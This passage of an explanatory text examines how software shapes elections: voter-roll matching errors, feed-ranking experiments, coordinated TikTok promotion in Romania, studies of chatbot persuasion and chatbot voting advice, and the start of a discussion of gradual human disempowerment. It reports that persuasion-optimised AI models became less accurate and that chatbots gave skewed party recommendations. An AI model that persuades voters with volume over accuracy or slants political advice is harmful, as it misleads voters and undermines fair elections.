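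About 21,700 apparent double votes remained after this subtraction, equivalent to some 33,000 nationwide, or one for every 4,000 voters. Even these may be mostly clerical errors. Charles Jeter, a state representative in North Carolina, seemed to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed next to his old registration in South Carolina. Nearly all the apparent double votes could be explained if clerks recorded 1.3% of registrations wrongly. In an audit in Philadelphia, 1% of registrations with no vote in the paper poll book had one in the electronic file. At that rate, the national estimate falls to about 10,000.

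To find out what would happen if officials cancelled the flagged registrations, the researchers obtained the lists Crosscheck had sent to Iowa. For about a third of the pairs, both states had the last four digits of the Social Security number. When the digits matched, the two registrations almost certainly belonged to the same person.

| Pairs with the same name, birth date and Social Security digits | 2012 | 2014 |
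|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 25,987 | 34,189 |
| Votes on both registrations | 7 | 9 |
| A vote on the earlier registration only | 2,542 | 2,018 |
| Votes on the earlier registration only, per double vote | 363 | 224 |

Indiana had told local officials to cancel an Indiana registration if its name and birth date matched those on a newer registration in another state. A similar rule applied to the 2012 pairs would have prevented 7 double votes and cancelled 2,542 registrations that people used to cast their only vote. Goel and colleagues conclude that such a rule would impede more than 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented.

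These 2,542 people had registered twice, so the software matched them correctly. The mistake is assuming that the older registration is the one no longer in use. Someone who moves away and later returns may vote on her original registration. Also, some states record the date a registration began, while others record the date it last changed.

Indiana's rule did not require the Social Security digits to match, so officials would also have cancelled the registrations of people who shared a name and birth date with a stranger. Adding the 2012 pairs with different digits brings the total to about 5,700 legitimate votes, or roughly 800 for each double vote. In another 65% of pairs, at least one state did not have the digits, so an official could not tell whether the two records belonged to the same person.

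The data come from only one state and its Crosscheck partners, and some voters would have noticed the cancellation and registered again in time. But even if double voting were ten times as common, the rule would still block dozens of legitimate votes for each double vote. Kansas suspended Crosscheck in December 2019 to settle a lawsuit, according to *Advancement on Security Applications of Private Intersection Sum Protocol* (2023).

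### Wisconsin's missing movers

Many states instead use the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a non-profit organisation that its member states govern. In October 2017 it told Wisconsin that 341,855 registered voters might have moved. The state sent each of them a postcard, and 6,153 replied that they still lived at the same address. It then removed the other 335,702.

Some of these people turned up to vote in the February 2018 primary. The state's election commission restored 12,133 registrations because the data behind their removal looked doubtful. For the three later elections that year, it also gave polling stations a separate "movers poll book". Voters listed in it could sign to confirm that they had not moved, and then vote.

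ERIC forbids its members to disclose the lists it sends them, so outsiders cannot normally measure its errors. Wisconsin's poll books, however, were public. For *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021) sampled 60,145 names from them and checked whether those people voted and from which address. They estimate that about 4% of the people listed statewide voted in 2018 from the address that ERIC had flagged as out of date. The error rate is at least that high, because this count misses people who had not moved but did not vote. Among those who did vote, the share was about 9%, which is probably an upper limit.

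The researchers also estimated each voter's likely race. The error rates in the table follow from their main results, which exclude some people who voted under a new registration number.

| Group | Voted from the flagged address, share of everyone listed | Same, share of those listed who voted |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2.8% | 10% |
| Black | 8.1% | 21% |
| Hispanic | 5.5% | 18% |
| Asian | 2.6% | 11% |

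Huber and colleagues suspect that minority voters were wrongly flagged more often because they move more often on average, and people who move often are harder to track. They do not suggest that anyone targeted minority voters. The difference between white and minority voters shrinks by about a third when they compare people in the same municipality. Other errors occurred because people had registered a car at a holiday home or at a child's college address. The Guardian's *Rightwing group nearly forced Wisconsin to purge thousands of eligible voters* describes a similar pattern in a later list of suspected movers, where wrong flags were more common in non-white and low-income areas.

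At least 27,000 people on the 2017 list, or 8%, had probably not moved. They include people who answered the postcard, people the commission restored and about 9,000 who voted from their registered address. The postcards caught fewer than a quarter of these errors. In a bank or an army, an employee checks the software's output, but Wisconsin left voters to check it and treated no reply as agreement that they had moved. Some recipients mistake such postcards for junk mail or a scam.

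Huber and colleagues still think that states should use ERIC, because most of the people it flagged had moved. They recommend more attempts to contact voters, and say that election-day registration and movers poll books reduce the harm from the remaining errors. Wisconsin could remove people at once because it is exempt from the National Voter Registration Act. Most states must follow this law and would probably have marked the voters inactive instead.

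### The federal citizenship check

Officials find it harder to check citizenship than addresses because the federal government has never kept a complete list of citizens. Their main tool is Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). For decades, agencies used it to check, one person at a time, whether immigrants qualified for public benefits.

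In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to help states check voters' citizenship. DHS then linked SAVE to Social Security data, added records of US-born citizens and let states check many voters at once, according to NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026). The new version started on 22 May 2025 without the usual public notice, as MeriTalk's *Judge Blocks Trump Administration Expansion of SAVE Verification Database* reports.

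By September 2026, 26 states had used SAVE to check more than 65 million voters, and it had flagged 28,635 of them, about one in 2,270, as potential noncitizens, the government told the Supreme Court. Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports these figures and the results in Texas, where SAVE flagged 2,724 of 18 million voters. Counties gave those flagged 30 days to prove their citizenship and removed anyone who did not answer. The state later found that about 20% of those flagged were citizens and reinstated them. It referred 117 for investigation as possible illegal voters.

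One of the citizens was Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and naturalised more than ten years ago. Denton County cancelled his registration while he was waiting for a new passport, according to AP's *Trump administration promotes program to check voter eligibility* (2026).

The 20% is a minimum, because a person who did not reply may still be a citizen. SAVE flagged 84 people in Denton County. Twelve proved they were citizens. Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but officials had registered them anyway. The other 58 did not reply, and the county removed them, although its officials believed most were eligible.

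The county's figures come from Popular Information's *The broken database that could upend the 2026 election*, a critical newsletter article that also covers St. Louis County, Missouri. SAVE flagged 691 voters there, and at least 81% of those flags were wrong. Officials there compared the names with other records, including passport data, while counties in Texas asked flagged voters for proof. Better checking may therefore partly explain the higher error rate in St. Louis County.

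### The case for SAVE

Supporters of SAVE point out that it clears nearly everyone. Justice Department lawyers argued that only a small number of naturalised voters might have wrong citizenship data in Social Security records, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*. The government also says federal law allows it to modernise the database and encourages agencies to share information. Kansas's secretary of state, Scott Schwab, once doubted that noncitizens were a significant fraud threat, but he now calls SAVE one of the most important tools states have.

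Some noncitizens do register and vote. *7 States Uncovered Noncitizen Voter Registrations as SAVE Act Debate Heightens* (Lucas, 2026) reports that at least seven states found noncitizens on their rolls in the first half of 2026. Lucas writes for The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet that later reported on county records the Republican National Committee had obtained. According to its article *One Noncitizen Voted 16 Times* (2026), the records include four noncitizens in Brazos County, Texas, who had each voted in three elections. Individual cases cannot show how common noncitizen voting is, but NPR reports that research and state reviews have found it extremely rare.

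SAVE can be very accurate across all voters and still often be wrong about the people it flags. Suppose 100 of a million registered voters are not citizens, and a check catches 95 of them but wrongly flags one citizen in 10,000. It would flag about 195 people, more than half of them citizens. The Patriot crews had the same problem in 2003, when the system's errors were rare per flight but common among the targets it engaged.

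### The courts and the 2026 election

On 22 June 2026 federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the new version of SAVE. She ruled that the government had violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the rules for making regulations, and that it had used citizenship data it knew to be unreliable. An appeals court voted two to one to leave her order in place, but on 25 September the Supreme Court suspended it while the case continues. Three justices dissented.

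By then it was too late for large removals. Federal law bars states from "systematically" removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, and that period had begun on 5 August. The Supreme Court's majority said that officials could still make individual inquiries, and that the judge's order had stopped the government from helping with them. It is unclear how much an official must check personally before acting on a name from a bulk search counts as an individual inquiry.

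SAVE did not lead to purges large enough to affect the midterm elections, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026). Its effect on voters depended on where they lived. The table combines the Texas and Missouri reports with Human Rights Watch's *US: New Hurdles to Having Votes Counted* (2026).

| Place | What officials did about voters in doubt | What happened if the voter did not reply |
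|---|---|---|
| Texas | Gave them 30 days to prove citizenship | The county removed her |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | Rechecked the list, then planned to write to those left on it | She would have 90 days to appeal |
| Utah | Sent letters over the summer | She got a postal ballot for federal races only |
| North Carolina | Wrote to nearly 1,400 people two days before early voting | She could still vote |
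| Alaska | Wrote to more than 3,000 people and marked them inactive | Her ballot counted only after officials verified her eligibility |

Utah sent federal-only ballots to more than 4,000 people who had not replied to letters from the state. They could vote in state races only if they came in person with proof of citizenship, although most people in Utah vote by post. Many who received the letters were older voters who had registered when the state did not ask for documents.

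In mid-October the federal government sent California a list of 20,000 "likely" noncitizens on its voter roll. The Justice Department wanted the state to verify their citizenship before counting their ballots. It warned every county by letter that officials who knowingly counted such ballots "risk becoming aiders and abettors to a federal crime". Several counties also received grand jury subpoenas.

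The list was poor. *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that experts from the University of California, Los Angeles, found that 42% of the names were not on California's current roll. Of the 81 people on the list sent to Santa Cruz County, more than half were not registered there, and some were listed with birth dates as late as 2044.

California already requires voters to sign their ballot envelopes, and election workers check the signatures. A signature can help confirm who cast a ballot but cannot prove citizenship. California voters also declare under penalty of perjury that they are citizens.

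Federal courts refused to make California set the ballots aside, and hours before election day the Supreme Court declined to intervene. On 2 November a judge in Washington, D.C., found that the government had no legal authority to distribute such lists. But the same day, an appeals court covering the western states let federal officials resume asking states to separate suspected noncitizens' ballots, according to PJ Media's *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Admin Can Request Noncitizen Ballot Separation* (2026), an article that strongly favours the administration. The Justice Department dropped its California lawsuit after the election, so a planned hearing on the list's accuracy never took place.

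### Who decides when a record is in doubt

The government has argued that it does not remove anyone from the rolls. *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026) attributes some of the harm that voters complained of to "the independent decisions of state officials". SCHUFA made much the same argument about its credit scores, and Europe's highest court rejected it because lenders relied so heavily on the scores. The argument is stronger here, since North Carolina and Texas used the same federal tool and treated voters quite differently. But the federal government has also pressed states to use SAVE. According to *Judge says Trump can't use Social Security data for voter roll purges* (Sneed, 2026), by June the government was seeking to punish states that did not.

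The software has little power in any of these cases. Legislators and senior officials decide what counts as a match, just as a bank's risk committee sets the threshold for a loan. They also decide what happens if the voter does not answer, which in Texas mattered more than the match. A Texas county clerk who doubts a result has little say, because state law requires her to remove anyone who fails to reply in time. In Missouri, 70 county clerks of both parties wrote to the state's legislative leaders that SAVE kept flagging people they knew to be citizens, including some they had registered at naturalisation ceremonies.

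Bulk matching also lets the federal government screen 65 million voters, which it could not have done when officials could check only one person at a time. Lavender let Israeli commanders carry out a policy for which they had too few analysts, and SAVE did something similar for the White House. In October the courts and county officials limited what the White House could do with the results. It could not easily have bypassed California's counties, because American states run elections and the counties held the ballots.

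A voter wrongly removed from the rolls needs time to correct the error. She may be able to register again, if her state's deadline has not passed, or cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they confirm she is eligible. This helps only if she can produce the proof in time and officials check it properly. If she learns of the removal after polling day, she has lost her vote in that election.

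Mistakes in the other direction also become permanent. Once officials have separated a ballot from its envelope and mixed it with the rest, they cannot remove it if the voter turns out not to be a citizen. The Justice Department gave this as its reason for dropping the California case, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s DOJ Ends California Suit Over Suspected Noncitizen Voters After Midterm Losses*. The inability to remove a ballot is also the best argument for checking the rolls early, when a citizen still has months to answer a letter.

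The public found out about the new SAVE quickly, because journalists reported on it and voting-rights groups sued within months of its launch. But by September 2026 the government had not published SAVE's error rate. The Supreme Court scheduled a hearing for 8 December in an Arizona case that could determine how close to an election states may act on such lists. The justices will consider whether the 90-day rule protects suspected noncitizens, and therefore also citizens whom officials mistake for noncitizens.

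## Feeds and chatbots and what voters see

Besides affecting who may vote through database matching, software affects what voters read before an election. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X each show a user a feed, a list of posts that ranking software has picked and sorted for that user alone. No employee approves the order. More recently, voters have begun to ask chatbots political questions, which the chatbots answer in private.

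### How a feed ranks posts

When a user opens the app, the software gathers posts it could show her, some from accounts she follows and some from strangers. For each post, it estimates how likely she is to react in various ways, such as liking, replying or sharing. It multiplies the probability of each reaction, *p*ᵢ, by a weight, *w*ᵢ, and adds up the results to get the post's score, Σ*w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ. It puts the post with the highest score first.

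Suppose the software has two posts for a voter called Maya. One is a neighbour's photograph of a new playground, and the other accuses a candidate of treason. A like has a weight of 1.

| | Playground | Accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that Maya likes it | 20% | 8% |
| Probability that she replies | 1% | 6% |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 2 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 10 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

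Maya sees the playground post first when replies have the lower weight, and the accusation first when they have the higher one. The order changes once a reply counts for more than 2.4 likes. Her tastes, the two posts and the software's predictions stay the same. Someone at the company decided that replies matter more, perhaps to encourage conversation, and may never have thought about accusations of treason.

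Platforms usually keep the real weights secret. In spring 2023 Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the previous October and later renamed X, published part of its ranking code. The documentation listed weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then answered, and −369 for a user's complaint about the post. One expected reply therefore counted as much as 27 expected likes. X can change these weights at any time.

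### Switching the ranking off

During the 2020 American election, academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest experiments so far on whether feed ranking changes political attitudes. According to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda".

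*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known of these experiments, which involved about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group of them had a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. They spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw about half as much uncivil content but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. The change of feed had no detectable effect on their political views, dislike of the other party, knowledge of the campaign or reported turnout.

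In one of two related Facebook experiments, removing all reshared posts from people's feeds reduced the political news they saw but left them no less polarised. In the other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable change on any of eight attitude measures. Extreme echo chambers were also uncommon, with only about one Facebook user in five getting more than three-quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources.

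These results are strong because the samples were large and the estimates precise. But the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues compared with the chronological one changed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency measures, which it called "break-glass" changes, to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election. The 2023 paper did not report them. Using another set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day.

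Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had applied throughout and lowered the ranked feed's share by 24%, the gap without them would have been about 22%. This is only a rough check, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the experiment began almost six weeks before the election. A surge of false stories after the vote could also have hidden part of the measures' effect. Meta's ordinary ranking may well have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would, but probably by a smaller margin than Guess and colleagues reported.

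The dispute matters less for the finding on attitudes, though Bagchi and colleagues think some of the other results might not recur with Meta's normal ranking. It is better evidence about who controls the feed, because Meta's managers were apparently able to cut the untrustworthy share of news views by about a quarter within weeks, without asking users or telling the public exactly what they had changed. They later withdrew the measures, and some employees said the company did so for the sake of growth.

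### Hostile posts and conservative posts on X

X did not cooperate with either of the two main experiments on its feed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from the summer of 2024 that did not need the company's help, because a browser extension re-sorted each person's feed as it loaded. A language model scored political posts on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile.

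The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who already saw some politics on X. The researchers left everyone's feed unchanged for three days. Over the next seven, they moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added a few to other people's, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Afterwards, everyone rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

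| | Participants | Hostile posts seen, compared with control group | Change in warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | −91% | +2.1 points |
| More hostile posts | 529 | +23% | −2.5 points |

Piccardi and colleagues published their study as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* in *Science* in November 2025. They compare each effect with about three years' change in American partisan feeling. Two points is still a small shift, and the experiment did not test whether it lasted. People also felt angrier and sadder while reading a more hostile feed, but that effect was gone by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no change in their experience of X, which supports Harari's claim that people can miss a shift in what influences them.

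Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to use either the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off.

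Switching on the ranked feed moved people to the right on several issues. Among users who started with the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't switch. The share hostile to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33.4% to 40.9%. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Democrats' views hardly changed, and neither did partisanship or dislike of the other party. Switching the ranked feed off did not change any of these views.

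The researchers also compared the first 100 posts that users saw in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while news organisations' share fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Users who switched to the ranked feed were also more likely to start following conservative activists.

### Why these results can all hold

Most of the apparent conflict probably arises because people keep following accounts they found through the ranked feed. A user who found an activist that way still sees his posts after she switches the ranking off. Gauthier and colleagues examined the chronological feeds of people they had moved to the ranked feed. Conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The Meta experiment only switched the ranking off, for people who had used it for years, so it could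 not show how the ranking had already affected them.

This explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users. They were older and better educated on average. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a user's wish to control what they see.

The experiments also differed in which posts they changed. A chronological feed changes thousands of posts of every kind, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less abuse but more content from unreliable sources. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the kind of post most likely to make people dislike the other party, so it is less surprising that their smaller experiment found an effect on that dislike.

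None of these studies can measure how ranking affects a whole country. If an experimenter gives one voter in a thousand a chronological feed, politicians and newspapers still write for the other 999, whose feeds promote whatever gets a reaction. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking can change attitudes indirectly by changing what people post. Both groups in the Meta experiment read posts by people who had an incentive to get reactions, so comparing the groups would miss this effect.

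### Outrage that nobody ordered

Harari told Gardels that social media was the first big catastrophe to come from letting software make decisions by itself. By his account, the companies set their algorithms to keep people on the site, and the algorithms learned to promote hate, fear and greed because these worked best. "Nobody instructed the AIs to spread hatred and outrage," he said, and he believed that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had not intended it.

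Good evidence supports part of this. The ranked Facebook feed contained almost twice as much uncivil content as the chronological one. On Twitter, people felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts picked by the ranking software than after reading chronological posts. But hatred may attract less attention than Harari thinks. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Downranking the hostile posts did not significantly reduce the time people spent on X, although a larger study might have found a small drop.

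Facebook's weighting of its "angry" button shows how long an unintended outcome can last. In 2021 Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post described internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had made public. In 2017 Facebook gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, because managers took emojis as a sign of stronger interest. An employee soon warned that this could favour spam and abuse. By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. The company reduced the angry reaction's weight in steps, reaching zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation, and their activity on the site did not fall.

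Harari's description fits at first, because managers wanted livelier conversations and got more anger, which they had not asked for. By 2019 at the latest it no longer fits, because the company knew about the effect and could have stopped it, but managers accepted it. Harari also blames these algorithms for endangering American democracy, a much larger claim that the experiments neither support nor rule out.

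A platform's owner can also intervene deliberately. In February 2023, a post by Musk about the Super Bowl got fewer views than one by President Biden. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that engineers then worked through the night and multiplied the score of Musk's posts by 1,000. Their sources said the engineers did this because Musk was angry and had demanded a fix. If so, the boost resulted from Musk's demand, and the software had no discretion over it.

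It is harder to say which of these explains the conservative tilt that Gauthier and colleagues measured later in 2023. Musk owned X by then, but he did not endorse Trump until July 2024. Research had found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content years before he bought the company. The tilt could therefore have arisen without anyone intending it, perhaps because conservative posts drew more reactions. Musk may also have added to it. Outsiders can't tell from the feed alone, because a ranking weight produces the same list whether someone chose it for political reasons or for profit.

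### Romania's annulled election

The people who exploited TikTok's ranking in Romania were apparently outside the company. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him in single figures, and he had declared no campaign spending. His videos had spread widely on TikTok in the preceding weeks.

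On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence reports that described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the last two weeks of the campaign. Nearly 800 of these dated from 2016 but had been almost inactive until then. One TikTok user had allegedly paid $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. The reports also said TikTok had not marked his videos as election material, as the rules required, and that he therefore reached more people than his rivals. TikTok denied treating him differently.

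Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, after Romanians abroad had already started voting in the second round. The judges cited undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology, which they said had distorted the vote and given the candidates unequal chances.

The method would exploit the formula that ranked Maya's posts. The software scores a new video by predicting how users will react to it, based partly on the reactions the video has already received. If thousands of coordinated accounts like it and comment on it within an hour, its score rises, and the software shows it to real users. Some of them like it too, which raises the score again. People can run such a campaign without access to TikTok's code, as long as they know what raises a video's score.

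The authorities alleged much more than they showed publicly. The declassified reports made a plausible case for coordinated and paid promotion, and said the methods resembled earlier Russian operations, but contained no proof that Russia had directed this one. Nobody has shown how many votes the videos changed, or that TikTok's staff set out to help Georgescu. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone and need to set out the violations and the evidence.

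In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the funding for one TikTok campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The party had paid for influencers to describe the qualities of a good president without naming anyone. Many commenters under their videos named Georgescu. The party said somebody had hijacked its campaign.

Whoever organised the accounts and payments influenced voters, and a rival party may have done so by accident. TikTok had more power than any of them, because it set the ranking and decided which accounts to remove, but it apparently used that power too late. Romania noticed the problem within two weeks, but only after more than nine million people had voted. The judges had the final say. In March 2025 the authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election, which Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest,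 won in May.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

A feed picks from what other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes its own argument and can answer a voter's objections. In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published large experiments on how well chatbots persuade people.

About two months before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They reported in *Nature* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. In an experiment published in *Science*, a team led by Kobi Hackenburg tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in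 Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to argue in the prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Those studies left open whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, compared the two in text conversations about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

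| Persuader | Average shift in the other person's view, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion contest among the public | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI figure combines results from the experiments with the public and with the debaters. The debaters were coached by being allowed to practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by about four points. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus, and the AI by 21.3%.

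The AI's main advantage was apparently volume. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Voters were poor reviewers here, much like Patriot crews with nothing to check a radar track against. Their suspicion that their partner was making things up was almost unrelated to whether it was.

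### From a changed mind to a changed vote

Most of these experiments measured what people said straight after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Because the effects fade, a campaign would have to reach people shortly before they vote or talk to them repeatedly.

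It would also have to get them to talk at all. The researchers paid their participants, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Suppose ten million people vote and a campaign persuades 2% of them to have such a conversation. If one in 50 of these 200,000 people switches to its candidate from the main rival, the campaign gains 4,000 votes and the rival loses 4,000, so the margin moves by 8,000 votes, or 0.08 percentage points. Now suppose half of all voters use an equally persuasive chatbot for advice, and it leans the same way with each of them. It reaches 25 times as many people, so the margin moves by two points, enough to decide a close election.

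Rival campaigns can hire the same chatbot, and their efforts may partly cancel out. The company that makes it can influence both sides' conversations, which neither campaign can do. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such a company could tilt a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if everybody has equal access. They also consider the possibility that cheap persuasion instead helps small charities and activists against richer opponents.

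A company's employees can change what a chatbot tells everyone. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI offers on X, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed almost at once because the replies were so odd. They would have much more trouble noticing if a chatbot gave one party's arguments a little more space.

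Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many votes chatbots changed in the 2026 elections, including the American midterms in November. Campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters, but that doesn't show that the messages changed any votes. Measuring the effect would require knowing who talked to which chatbot and how they later voted, but the companies hold the conversations and the ballot is secret. The experiments show that a chatbot can change what people say they think, although its effect on election results remains unknown.

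### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Many voters seek out chatbots for political information themselves. In a survey by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues of Britain's AI Security Institute, about 13% of eligible voters had used one to inform their choice in the 2024 general election. In the researchers' experiments, chatbots improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did.

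Asking a chatbot which party to vote for is riskier. In October 2025, shortly before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. It gave them the views of invented voters and compared their advice with that of the two main Dutch voting guides, which match a person's answers against the parties' stated positions. In 56% of cases the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first. One chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. The chatbots hardly ever recommended certain other parties, such as the Christian Democrats, even to voters whose views exactly matched those parties' programmes.

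Probably nobody intended this result, since four competing companies are unlikely to have conspired to promote two opposing parties. The models may have favoured these parties because people write about them most. But voters who trusted the advice would have had the same experience if an owner had arranged it. The test measured only what the chatbots recommended, not whether anyone followed the advice. Both favoured parties lost seats in the election, though they might have lost more without the chatbots.

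A voting guide can also contain bias, because someone writes its questions and chooses its formula. But its makers can publish both, and anyone can enter the same answers and get the same advice. A chatbot may answer differently after an update or a small change in the question's wording. The Dutch authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on chatbot makers to prevent this use.

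### What outsiders can inspect

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders more access to the large platforms than they have anywhere else. Its strictest rules cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them.

| What the DSA opens up | To whom | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The main factors in the ranking | Everyone | The platform need not publish exact weights |
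| Advertisements and who paid for them | Everyone | Misses payments that influencers do not declare |
| Public posts and counts of reactions | Researchers who meet set conditions | Does not show what each user saw |
| Internal data, such as recommendations and the results of tests on users | Researchers whom a national regulator has approved | The platform can object on grounds of security or trade secrets |
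| How the ranking works and how the company tested it | The Commission and national regulators | Regulators do not have to publish what they learn |

Since 29 October 2025, researchers studying risks within the EU, including risks to elections, have been able to apply for platforms' internal data. They could in principle repeat the Meta experiment's comparison without Meta's cooperation, by requesting the results of tests that a platform has already run on its own users. A researcher studying only the American midterms has no such right and depends on browser extensions, volunteers or the company's cooperation. Such cooperation is rare, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025).

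Platforms have resisted even the easier requests. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. It had opened a formal case against TikTok in December 2024, soon after the Romanian court's ruling, over whether the company had done enough to stop people manipulating its ranking during elections.

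An owner's secret adjustment is the hardest for outsiders to detect, because they need to know how the ranking worked before. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms do not register important changes to their algorithms, and that the timing and effects of most of Meta's 63 emergency measures are still not public. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to keep internal documents about future changes to its ranking for the rest of that year. A regulator with those documents could learn who asked for a change and why, which no study of the feed can reveal.

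## Whether many small delegations add up to a loss of human control

In most of the cases so far, an institution lost control of some decisions, but people above or outside it could still step in. Managers at a Chinese lender took back its loan decisions, exchanges cancelled trades, and courts limited what the White House could do with lists of suspected noncitizens. Harari's claim is about whole societies, which have nobody outside them to step in. A society might still be in control after its banks and armies have delegated thousands of decisions, or it might have lost control even though each delegation looked sensible.

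*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument that many small delegations could add up to a loss of human control. It calls people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The loss it describes could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

### From needing people to doing without them

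Economies, states and cultures give people at least some of what they want. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but the systems also depend on people. A government that needs skilled workers builds schools, and a ruler who needs soldiers can't treat their families too badly. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than voting does, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

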